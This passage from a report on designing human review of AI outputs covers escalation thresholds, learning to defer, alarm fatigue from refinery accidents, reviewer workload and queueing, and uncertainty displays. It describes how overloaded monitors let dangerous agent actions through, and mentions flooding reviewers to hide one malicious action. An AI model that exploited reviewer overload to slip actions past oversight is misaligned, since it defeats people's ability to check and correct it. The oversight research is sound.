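Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of misreading a blurred scan and the radiologist has a 32% chance. On a clear scan with an unfamiliar implant, the AI has an 8% chance of error and the radiologist 1%. An uncertainty threshold of 10% would escalate the blurred scan, where the radiologist is slightly worse, and leave the implant scan to the AI. Learning to defer would send the implant scan to the radiologist and leave the blurred one to the AI. The blurred scan still needs attention, but the useful response is to take another image.

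The threshold should also depend on what it would cost an AI agent to finish the task alone. Under the formula in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, an agent partway through a task should ask for help more readily when the remaining work would cost more.

To predict the person's accuracy, developers need past cases with a known answer and an independent human judgement. If the people who made those judgements worked without the AI, the predictions may be too optimistic, because reviewers who see a wrong suggestion often follow it. Human accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule compares the AI with the person's reliability at that moment, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers whose accuracy falls as their workload increases.

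CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, applies "learning to defer" to medical images. It uses past cases to find the range of AI scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and refers cases in that range to a clinician. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues reported results on past breast-screening cases from the UK. CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the cases were historical, the test couldn't show how radiologists would behave if the AI had already removed the easy cases.

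The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious policy on current patients. The AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each woman's scan, so a person still saw every image. The trial's results, described earlier, are good evidence for giving high-risk cases more expert time, but we can't infer from them whether leaving low-risk scans unread would be safe.

### When reviewers disagree about what counts as an error

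All these calculations assume that people can agree, at least afterwards, on which cases were wrong. A biopsy can settle whether a patient had cancer, but there may be no such test for whether an AI agent should have installed a software package without asking.

Turan had three simulated reviewers, each a language model playing a role, label the same 125 agent actions. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the cautious and pragmatic reviewers agreed less (0.42). Because the roles were written to differ, the experiment can't show how much real reviewers would disagree.

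It does show how much a policy's measured quality can depend on the reviewer's standard. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe and 80 unsafe, while the pragmatic one considered 87 safe and 38 unsafe. If a policy escalated exactly the 80 actions that the cautious reviewer considered unsafe, its positive predictive value would be 100% by the cautious standard but at most 48% (38 of 80) by the pragmatic one. Turan's own labels came from one person, and the majority view of the simulated reviewers matched them 74% of the time.

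Two engineers may agree that a command has a 2% chance of breaking a test server but disagree about how much breaking it would matter. In that case, reviewers can estimate *p* and the organisation can decide *L*. Turan weighted allowing the worst actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss. Turan acknowledges that a smaller ratio would have given a different result.

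Other disagreements come from unclear evidence or unclear rules, and these need different remedies. Bachar and colleagues had their models report whether a moderation case lacked evidence or fell into a gap in the policy. They propose sending cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers and using cases that expose gaps to improve the policy. Until a gap is fixed, reviewers may decide the same unclear point differently every day. Lonkar recommends keeping each reviewer's original label and marking a case as ambiguous when the evidence can't settle it, instead of inventing a single right answer.

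If qualified people still disagree, a threshold can specify how much objection is enough to stop an action, but it can't separate safe actions from dangerous ones. A team could have several people label a sample of actions and train the risk score to predict what share of them would want to intervene. A threshold of 30% would then send an action to a person if the score predicts that at least 30% of reviewers would want to stop it. For irreversible actions, the team might choose 10%.

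## Fit the escalations to the reviewers' capacity

An escalation threshold can be right for each individual case and still send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations had the same problem with alarms, and engineering bodies in those industries now recommend limits on how many alarms one operator receives.

The main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and two closely related standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets.

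| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in normal operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An *alarm flood* starts when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant respond.

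The evidence for these numbers is weaker than their place in international standards might suggest. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to set their own numbers. These numbers also come from older editions. The IEC revised its standard in 2022, and EEMUA (2024) has issued a fourth edition of its guide.

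An organisation that reviews AI outputs can still copy the method, which starts from the time one case takes. In the running example, a review costs $5. If that pays for six minutes of work, the looser policy's 1,140 escalations take 114 hours a day and the stricter policy's 316 take about 32. If each person reviews for six hours a day, the looser policy needs 19 reviewers and the stricter one six. If the organisation chooses the looser policy with only six reviewers, each reviewer gets 190 cases a day and has less than two minutes per case.

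### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in and couldn't get out. Staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. The official investigation found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people.

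Even if the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have received them at about 12 times the rate that counts as a flood. The alarms didn't cause the accident, but the investigators found that warnings about the real fault were lost among less important ones, and that too many alarms had a high priority. The standards now suggest that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

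It would have been hard to predict this from the plant's average alarm rate on a quiet day. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most. An AI review team should likewise plan for its worst hour as well as its average day, because a new form or a faulty software update could lower the AI's confidence on thousands of cases at once.

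A lower rate can also do damage if it goes on long enough. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms. The control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, only two or three every ten minutes. During one incident it received 8,500.

### Remove alarms that need no action

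IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". So a message that a pump has stopped as planned isn't an alarm, as the engineering company ABB points out in its presentation *Alarm Management* (2021). *Alarm rationalisation* means checking each alarm against written principles and recording why it exists. The team should be able to name each alarm's cause, the consequence if nobody responds, and an action for the operator to take. HSE adds that the operator must have enough time to act before the situation gets worse.

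The same test applies to an AI's flags. Suppose an insurer's system flags a claim because it can't read the scanned form. The cause is a poor scan, the consequence is that the claim may go to the wrong department, and the action is to correct the claim type or ask for a new scan. A flag labeled only "low confidence" fails the test because the reviewer can't tell what to look for. If nobody can name a useful action for a type of flag, the system should log it without alerting reviewers.

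Reviewing every alarm in a plant takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. A team should review the full list if the alarm numbers stay poor or if too many alarms have high priority. The review needs a facilitator, experts from several disciplines and the operators. Before changing any settings, the team can use the last month or year of alarms to calculate how many would have occurred under the new ones.

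An AI team with labelled cases can learn more from such a replay than a refinery can, because it can count both the flags that a change would remove and the real errors among them. A rule that raises 300 flags a day and catches one real error a month is an obvious candidate for removal, unless missing that error would be a disaster.

Unnecessary alarms multiply partly because alarms are so easy to create. ABB notes that until the 1970s each alarm took up space on a control panel, so engineers had to justify it, whereas a modern system lets them add one with a mouse click. Similarly, a developer can write an escalation rule in a minute without seeing the hours of review it causes.

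### Does reducing alarms help?

ABB reports that after it led an alarm rationalisation project at an Egyptian gas plant, alarms fell from 400 to 8 per ten minutes and shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. ABB is a vendor reporting on its own work, and there was no comparison plant. Shutdowns also set off alarms, so alarms may have fallen partly because the plant was running better.

Hospital results are more modest. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* reports that recorded alarms in an intensive-care unit fell 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, after the unit changed its default alarm settings and trained its nurses. The study found these changes insufficient to reduce the nurses' alarm fatigue. Only 24 nurses completed the surveys both before and after the change, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, it is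 a reason not to treat a lower alarm count as proof that staff are less fatigued.

Targeted changes can also fail to reduce the total load. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* found that software for adjusting alarms to the patient cut the time spent in four types of alarm by 6%, but the total duration of medium- and high-priority alarms barely changed.

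A broader package of changes did better in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, a study of anaesthesia staff. Adverse outcomes linked to the monitors' threshold settings fell from 25 in 30 cases to 14 in 30, and those linked to staff's awareness of monitor alarms fell from 23 to 11. With so few cases and several changes made together, we can't tell which change helped. Overall, the evidence that removing alarms reduces the load is much stronger than the evidence that it improves people's responses to the remaining alarms.

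### When more escalation catches fewer errors

If reviewers do respond worse as cases pile up, they can catch fewer errors in a longer queue than in a shorter one. In the running example, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors in the stricter policy's queue catch 108 a day. The looser policy's queue contains 160 errors a day, so it does better only if reviewers catch more than 67.5% of them (108/160). The extra 824 reviews also cost $4,120, as much as about eight uncorrected errors, which raises the break-even catch rate to about 73%.

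The 90% figure is a reasonable starting point for a good review process. HSE's *Control systems* notes that engineers typically assume that, even in a well-designed system, an operator has a one-in-ten chance of failing to take the correct action.

Turan's simulated reviewer, who loses two percentage points of reliability per review after the first *C* reviews, never drops below 20%. After ℓ reviews, reliability is

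r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

As the escalation rate rises, the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through by itself, but the reviewer tires and approves more of them. Safety therefore improves up to a point and then gets worse, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviews before decline (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at best rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
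|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Capacity mattered more than the threshold. A team with capacity for 50 reviews that escalated everything let through 39% of the dangerous actions, slightly fewer than a team with capacity for 25 that used the best policy. If the model is even roughly right, a team that can afford a second reviewer may gain more from hiring one than from fine-tuning the threshold.

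Turan's result depends on how fast reviewers tire, so it helps to test other rates. Each of the six reviewers sees about 53 cases a day under the stricter policy and 190 under the looser one. If they catch 90% of errors in the first 53 cases and their catch rate then falls by a fixed amount with each further case, the looser policy stops more errors as long as the drop is less than about 0.45 percentage points per case. At Turan's rate of two points per case, with the same floor of 20%, reviewers under the looser policy would catch only about 46% of the errors shown to them, or 73 a day, and the stricter policy would be far better.

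Recall fell much more slowly in a 1997 study that Zhang and colleagues cite, in which radiologists' recall on mammograms dropped from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings, or 0.12 percentage points per reading. If the six reviewers' recall fell at that rate, they would still catch about 84% of the errors in the long queue, and the looser policy would be clearly better.

That may not hold for an AI review queue, because the radiologists weren't deciding whether to approve an AI's answer, and the calculation ignores the cut in time per case from six minutes to under two. There is also direct evidence of a decline over a session of permission prompts.

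### Assign cases according to workload

FALCON, which Zhang and colleagues built to allow for reviewers' falling accuracy, keeps a running count of the reviewer's workload. The count rises by one with each case passed to the reviewer and stays the same when the AI decides. It resets to zero each session, on the assumption that people recover overnight.

A *fatigue curve* turns the count into an expected accuracy. Accuracy rises to a peak as the reviewer warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one set of simulations, reviewers started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and ended at 40% to 50%. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to pass to the reviewer, accounting for the fatigue each one adds. During training, it is also penalized if the reviewer's share of cases falls outside set limits, such as 55% to 65%.

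Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four existing methods on four image datasets. Its accuracy, averaged over all possible divisions of work between person and AI, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best rival's. The lead was about 4 points when simulated reviewers tired quickly, in a pattern FALCON hadn't trained on. But FALCON still led by more than 2 points when reviewers stayed accurate throughout, so tracking fatigue probably doesn't account for all of its advantage.

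Turan assumes the shape of fatigue without measuring it, and so do Zhang and colleagues. FALCON's simulated reviewers never take a break, and an easy case tires them as much as a hard one. Even the test that Zhang and colleagues call a human study used simulated people whose accuracy followed the 1997 mammography curve.

FALCON's approach also has the troubling consequence that two patients with equally doubtful scans could get different treatment because one scan arrived at nine in the morning and the other at four in the afternoon, when the system calculated that consulting the radiologist was no longer worthwhile. Cases that can wait would be better given to a fresh reviewer or held until the next morning.

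DeCCaF deals with a different limit, the number of cases each expert can take. Turan describes it as treating each expert's error rate as fixed and assigning cases according to that limit and the cost of errors. Suppose a senior and a junior reviewer each have time for one more case. The senior has a 5% chance of misjudging a printed contract and a 10% chance of misjudging a handwritten one. For the junior, the chances are 10% and 40%.

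The senior is better at both contracts, so a system that assigns each case as it arrives might give the senior the printed one and leave the handwritten one to the junior. The expected number of errors is then 0.45. Swapping the cases reduces it to 0.20, because the senior's skill matters much more on the handwritten contract. An organisation can do this without machine learning by reserving its best reviewers for the types of case that others most often get wrong.

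### Choose a route for each case

Many doubtful cases don't need a person's immediate attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting automated policies handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

| Route | Suitable cases | Example at an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A rule decides | Low stakes, easy to reverse, clear criterion | Pay a $20 claim that has a matching receipt |
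| Second automated check | Independent data can settle the doubt | Compare a policy number with the customer database |
| Batch for later | Needs human judgement but can wait | Sort claims of unclear type each afternoon |
| One reviewer now | Delay does harm, and any trained reviewer can judge | Authorise a hotel for a family whose house has flooded |
| Specialist | A general reviewer would do no better than the AI | Assess a rare medical condition |
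| Two reviewers | A mistake would be serious and hard to undo | Cancel a policy for suspected fraud |

The first step is to determine whether a rule or an independent check can settle the case. If neither can, the route depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how long the case can wait and who can judge it. These criteria can conflict. An email to the wrong customer may be trivial or disastrous depending on its contents, but nobody can unsend it, so any human review has to happen before it is sent.

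Each route also needs a rule for whom to notify and when. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes such a rule for a particle detector at a US laboratory. Critical alarms go out at once, day or night, while non-critical ones that occur at night wait until business hours. One named coordinator carries the phone that receives the alarms. Critical alarms also go to the laboratory's dispatchers, who have a prioritised list of experts to call. No one person is responsible for an AI flag sent to a shared inbox, so each team member may assume that someone else has dealt with it.

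The cost rule helps decide when a second reviewer is worthwhile. In the looser queue, 14% of cases contain an error, and a first reviewer who catches 90% of these leaves errors in 1.4% of cases. If a second reviewer catches half of those, each second review prevents an expected loss of 0.7% × $500, or $3.50, which is less than the $5 it costs. If an error costs $5,000, the same review prevents an expected loss of $35. Using two reviewers on every case would therefore waste money and capacity, but a second review can save several times what it costs when errors are most expensive.

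### Repeats, waiting times and full queues

Merging related flags reduces the load without hiding a problem. If a supplier changes its bank details and the AI flags all 200 of its invoices, the reviewer has one question to answer, so the system should present it once with the invoices attached. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes research in which two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day alarm flood. Merging also avoids the repetition that made clinicians less likely to accept reminders. One of the 200 invoices may have a separate fault, so the system should group flags only when they share a cause and keep any invoice with a second flag as a separate case.

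Control rooms also use delays and *dead bands* to stop an alarm from switching on and off as a measurement hovers around its limit. With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the condition lasts. With a dead band, the alarm resets only after the measurement has moved clearly back to normal. An AI system could wait an hour before flagging a missing document that usually arrives by itself. It could also reopen a cleared case only if the risk score rises by a set margin.

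Even when a team has enough hours in total, cases can wait a long time. Suppose one reviewer handles ten cases an hour on average, and arrivals and review times vary randomly. The standard formula for such a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(10 − λ) hours, where λ is the average number of arrivals per hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
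|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |

A manager who keeps reviewers busy every minute will therefore have long queues, and reviewers who can see a long queue may start to rush. Reviewers need some slack if urgent cases are to get quick decisions. Sharing a queue also helps. If two reviewers each receive nine cases an hour in separate queues, a case takes an average of an hour from arrival to decision. If they draw the same 18 cases from a single queue, the average drops to about 32 minutes. This works only if both reviewers can judge every case.

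An average wait can hide a few cases that wait for days, especially when urgent work keeps pushing them back. Each route should have a maximum wait, after which the case moves up the queue or goes to another person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long cases have been waiting for approval and limiting each reviewer's load for each risk level and time period. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

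The worst response to a full queue is to approve the cases nobody has reviewed in time, because cases then go unreviewed when the system's outputs are most uncertain. Holding every case isn't always safe either. A delayed payment may inconvenience one customer but leave another without food, and an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database could do more damage than one that finishes. For each type of case, the organisation should decide in advance what happens when no reviewer is free, and choose the outcome that is easiest to correct later.

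If the system has to raise the escalation threshold temporarily, it should record which cases would normally have gone to a person, so reviewers can check them once the queue clears. An attacker may also flood reviewers with requests deliberately, to hide one malicious action among hundreds of harmless ones.

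## Show uncertainty so that reviewers can use it

Even a reviewer with enough time for every case depends on the screen to show how uncertain the AI's answer is and where it might be wrong. An uncertainty signal can take several forms, which the table illustrates with examples for an invented insurance claim.

| Form | Example | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | "Check this claim" | Decide whether to open the case |
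| Graded warning | An amber or red label | Open the most doubtful cases first |
| Number | "Wrong about 4 times in 10" | Weigh the risk against the cost of a check |
| Range | "Repairs: $2,000 to $9,000" | See whether the doubt crosses a limit, such as $5,000 |
| Hedged sentence | "This is probably water damage" | Take in the doubt while reading the answer |
| Marks on doubtful parts | The repair date in yellow | Check that part first |
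| Stated reason for doubt | "The date doesn't match the invoice" | Open the document that can settle the question |

Forms near the bottom of the table can help more because they give the reviewer something to check. They are also harder to produce, because the AI has to identify why it is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is.

### Graded warnings

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed *likelihood alarms*, which have several levels, rather than just on and off, to show the operator how likely an alert is to be real. Their experiment had only four participants, and the likelihood alarm helped only when the workload was high.

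In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested the idea with 60 people. They ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an automatic system checked containers of the plant's product, about 30% of which were faulty. For every 100 containers, the system gave 68 alerts, of which 43% were real. Half the participants saw every alert in red. For the other half, 16 of the 68 alerts were red (88% real) and 52 were amber (29% real).

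Some participants had to decide whether to repair a container without inspecting it. With the binary alarm, they acted on about 70% of alerts. With the graded alarm, they acted on 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber ones, and made fewer wrong decisions. Other participants could open a picture that showed whether the container needed repair. They made far fewer mistakes than the first group, and the graded alarm no longer improved accuracy. But it saved them work. They inspected 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones, and completed more orders than people with the binary alarm.

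Reviewers of AI output can usually open the case, so graded flags are more likely to save them time than to prevent errors. Participants saved time by repairing most of the red containers without looking, but 12% of red alerts were false. A reviewer who did the same with an AI's answers would overturn correct ones because they were flagged red.

Grades can still help a reviewer who opens only some of the cases. In the running example, cases above the stricter threshold could get a red flag (316 cases, 38% of them wrong) and the other 824 an amber one (5% wrong). Suppose the share of each type of flag that a reviewer opens equals the share that mark real errors. The reviewer then opens about 160 cases a day, whether there is one type of flag or two. Those cases include about 22 errors with one type and about 48 with two, because most of the cases opened in the two-flag system are red.

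More alert levels don't necessarily help people catch more faults. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students decide whether to repair containers they couldn't inspect, using either a binary alarm or a graded one with two or three types of alert. Students with three types made the fewest wrong decisions, but the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, with no significant drop in missed faults. These students acted on all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and only one of the 34 yellow ones. Since 18% of yellow alerts were real, they left about six faults per 100 containers unrepaired among the yellow alerts alone.

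Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students were treating a yellow alert like a green light. The same laboratory later tested a stricter binary alarm, and 69% of its alerts were real. People missed fewer faults with this alarm than with any of the other systems, even though it flagged fewer of them, because they acted on nearly every alert.

That is a good argument for a strict threshold when people can't check an alert. When they can, the looser threshold may still be cheaper, as the earlier cost comparison showed, but only if reviewers open the amber cases. If they don't, the 40 errors among those cases go through despite being flagged. Faults were also far more common in the experiments than errors are in most AI queues. In the running example, even red flags would be false 62% of the time, so reviewers would probably respond to them less readily than the students did.

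### Confidence scores

A number allows finer distinctions than a color, but it doesn't always improve people's decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw an accurate score for how often the AI was right about similar people, such as 8 times out of 10.

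People who saw the AI's confidence scores followed it more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas people without scores followed it about equally often at every confidence level. But their final accuracy was no better. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. So even when a low score gave people good reason to doubt the AI's answer, they had no better answer to replace it with.

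The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from the AI. This made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI, perhaps because it was hardly less accurate without that fact (83% in general testing, down from 84%). With only nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that a low confidence score, such as 55%, is most useful to a reviewer who can consult something the AI couldn't, such as the claimant or last year's scan, rather than only the same blurred image.

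Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each person had help from an AI whose confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. The researchers told participants that the AI's accuracy in earlier tests was either 60% or 90%. Halfway through, participants learned that the AI had been right on either 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases.

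Higher scores made people think the AI's predictions were more likely to be right, by about seven percentage points in one comparison, but did not reliably make them follow the AI more often. Higher stated accuracy did lead people to follow it more often. Before the halfway feedback, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer more often when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%, by 5.5 percentage points in one comparison. After the feedback, the accuracy people had observed had an even larger effect.

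Twenty cases are too few to judge an AI by. In the second half of the study, the AI was right on 16 of 20 cases in every group, so the earlier feedback had understated its accuracy for some people and overstated it for others. A reviewer who has just seen twenty correct answers may likewise pay little attention to a low score on the next one.

The results of these two experiments seem to conflict on whether scores change behavior, but the experiments varied the scores differently. Each person in the income task saw scores from 50% to 100% and could compare cases, while each person in the dating task saw only low scores or only high ones. Reviewers may therefore respond more to differences between scores than to their absolute level, in which case a score that always lies between 92% and 96% gives them little to act on.

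Making the AI's overall accuracy easier to understand may not be enough either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies made the figure clearer but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the AI or how well they performed with it.

There is less evidence about ranges. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored an AI that sorted images. They did better with a calibrated model that gave confidence intervals than with one that was highly confident whether or not it was right. This supports testing the signal before showing it, but the experiment didn't compare ranges with single numbers.

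When the AI chooses from a few possible answers, the screen can show a probability for each. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing part of a pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles each person saw. People without AI solved 25%, and people who saw the AI's answer and all its probabilities solved 60.5%. That was the highest score of any group, but it was not significantly higher than the score of people who saw only the AI's answer.

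The researchers then tried a simple rule on the same data. They used the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's. This raised accuracy to 69.5%. That figure may be too optimistic because they devised the rule after the experiment, but it suggests that software can sometimes make better use of probabilities than the people who see them.

### Hedged sentences

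A language model can also express doubt in the answer itself, as in "I'm not sure, but this looks like water damage". Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that such hedges made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, according to Poelitz and colleagues. Lower acceptance helps only if the additional answers people reject are mostly wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read records of the puzzle game described earlier. For each move, the AI reported which piece it had placed, and the reader chose to accept the move, change it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions.

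| What the reader saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

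For the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, which no real system could do. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, the hedges did more harm than good. Compared with the description alone, acceptance of right moves fell by about 19 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong moves fell by only 7. The hedges were worded the same in both versions, so their placement made the difference. On these moves, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong.

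If reviewers of the hypothetical 1,140-case queue reacted the same way, they would accept about 11 fewer errors but question or reject about 180 more correct answers. Real reviewers would probably do better because they could open the case, whereas these participants couldn't see the board and their choices had no effect on the game. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more cautious tone is always safer.

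The precise description expressed no doubt, yet it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without affecting acceptance of right ones. A reader told that the AI placed "the blue spiral", rather than just the piece, can compare that with the instruction. People who were shown the board caught even more errors, but they also accepted fewer of the right moves.

### Explanations and highlights

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 participants. Longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

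Cohen and colleagues found much the same with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%.

The result was very different for logic questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw the AI's answer with its written explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't.

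This may be because readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can check a written account of a visual pattern. But the logic test had only 20 people in each group, and explanations written by human experts helped much less than the AI's. Even the people who did best corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a heatmap of the parts of a puzzle that had most influenced the AI. People who saw it did no better than people who saw only the answer. This is weak evidence about whether marking uncertain parts helps, because an AI may rely heavily on a part it has read correctly, such as a policy number. To direct a reviewer to likely errors, the marks should show where the AI's reading is uncertain, such as at a smudged digit.

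A stated reason can help if it refers to evidence the reader can see. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But people also trusted explanations because of features such as quotations, which were not the best predictors of whether the AI was right.

One question in the tournaments asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. A second AI correctly answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Anyone who relied on the confidence scores would have chosen the wrong answer, but could have found the error by reading the first AI's explanation carefully.

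An AI's stated reason for doubt can mislead reviewers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. For example, an AI that gives a blurred date as its reason for doubt may also have confused two customers. Reviewers should start with the stated reason but also check for errors elsewhere.

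### What flags do to unflagged cases

If a system marks some items as doubtful, people may assume it has checked the rest. A reviewer who sees one yellow field on a form may skip the twenty white ones. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with news headlines and called it the *implied truth effect*. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, people became more inclined to believe the false headlines that had no warning. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, presumably because people no longer took a missing warning as a sign of approval.

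It isn't clear how strongly the effect applies to AI output. The puzzle experiment tests this indirectly, because none of the hand-placed hedges was on a right move. If those hedges had made the unhedged moves seem safer, people should have accepted more of the right moves, but acceptance of right moves fell slightly, from 79% to 74%. That is mild evidence against the effect, although the averages don't show how people treated unhedged wrong moves.

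The income experiment is more worrying. People who saw confidence scores followed the AI more often when the scores were high, which was sensible because the scores were accurate. But if an AI makes many confident errors, the same display could lead reviewers to accept more of those errors.

When a language model doesn't hedge, that is especially weak evidence that it is right. The models that Poelitz and colleagues tested almost never hedged unless the researchers added the hedge, even though one of them placed the wrong piece in nearly half of its moves. A safer display would label each field "doubtful", "matches the customer database" or "not checked", so that a field without a warning doesn't look approved. The evidence for this comes from research on headlines, so a team should test it on its own reviewers.

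### Four design rules

The evidence about displays is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Attempts to help people do this worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so experienced reviewers may respond differently. The following rules are therefore starting points.

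1. Show doubt where it can change the decision. If a claim needs approval above $5,000, an estimate of $3,500 to $4,600 can go through without a warning, but one of $2,000 to $9,000 needs a check. The reviewer should also have some way to resolve the doubt. The evidence is one small experiment, in which people who knew that an answer was doubtful had nothing better to replace it with.

2. Say what is doubtful and how to check it. "The repair date on page 2 is hard to read; compare it with the invoice" is more useful than "low confidence". The puzzle and trivia results give this rule moderate support, because specific information helped people reject wrong answers. But neither experiment tested a stated reason for doubt directly.

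3. Keep the same wording for the same probability. If "probably" means 60% on one screen and 90% on another, reviewers can't learn what it means. The students in the alarm experiments learned to respond differently to each color, but each color had a fixed meaning and they had practiced on it with feedback. None of these experiments tested what happens when the meaning changes, so the support is indirect. Frequencies such as "wrong about 4 times in 10" are a good choice, since *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* cites earlier work in which people understood them better than probabilities. Scores from different AIs need a common scale before they appear side by side.

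4. Never show a score that nobody has tested on similar cases. The puzzle experiment gives this rule its most direct support, because hedges based on a useless signal made people reject many right moves. That comparison was exploratory, but the image-sorting experiment points in the same direction. A bad score may also do damage beyond the case it appears on. Koch describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone.

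## Organise the review so that people think before they agree

Even with a well-designed screen, a reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may never form their own opinion. Several procedures are meant to prevent this by changing the order of the work, slowing it down or bringing in another person.

### Judge the case first

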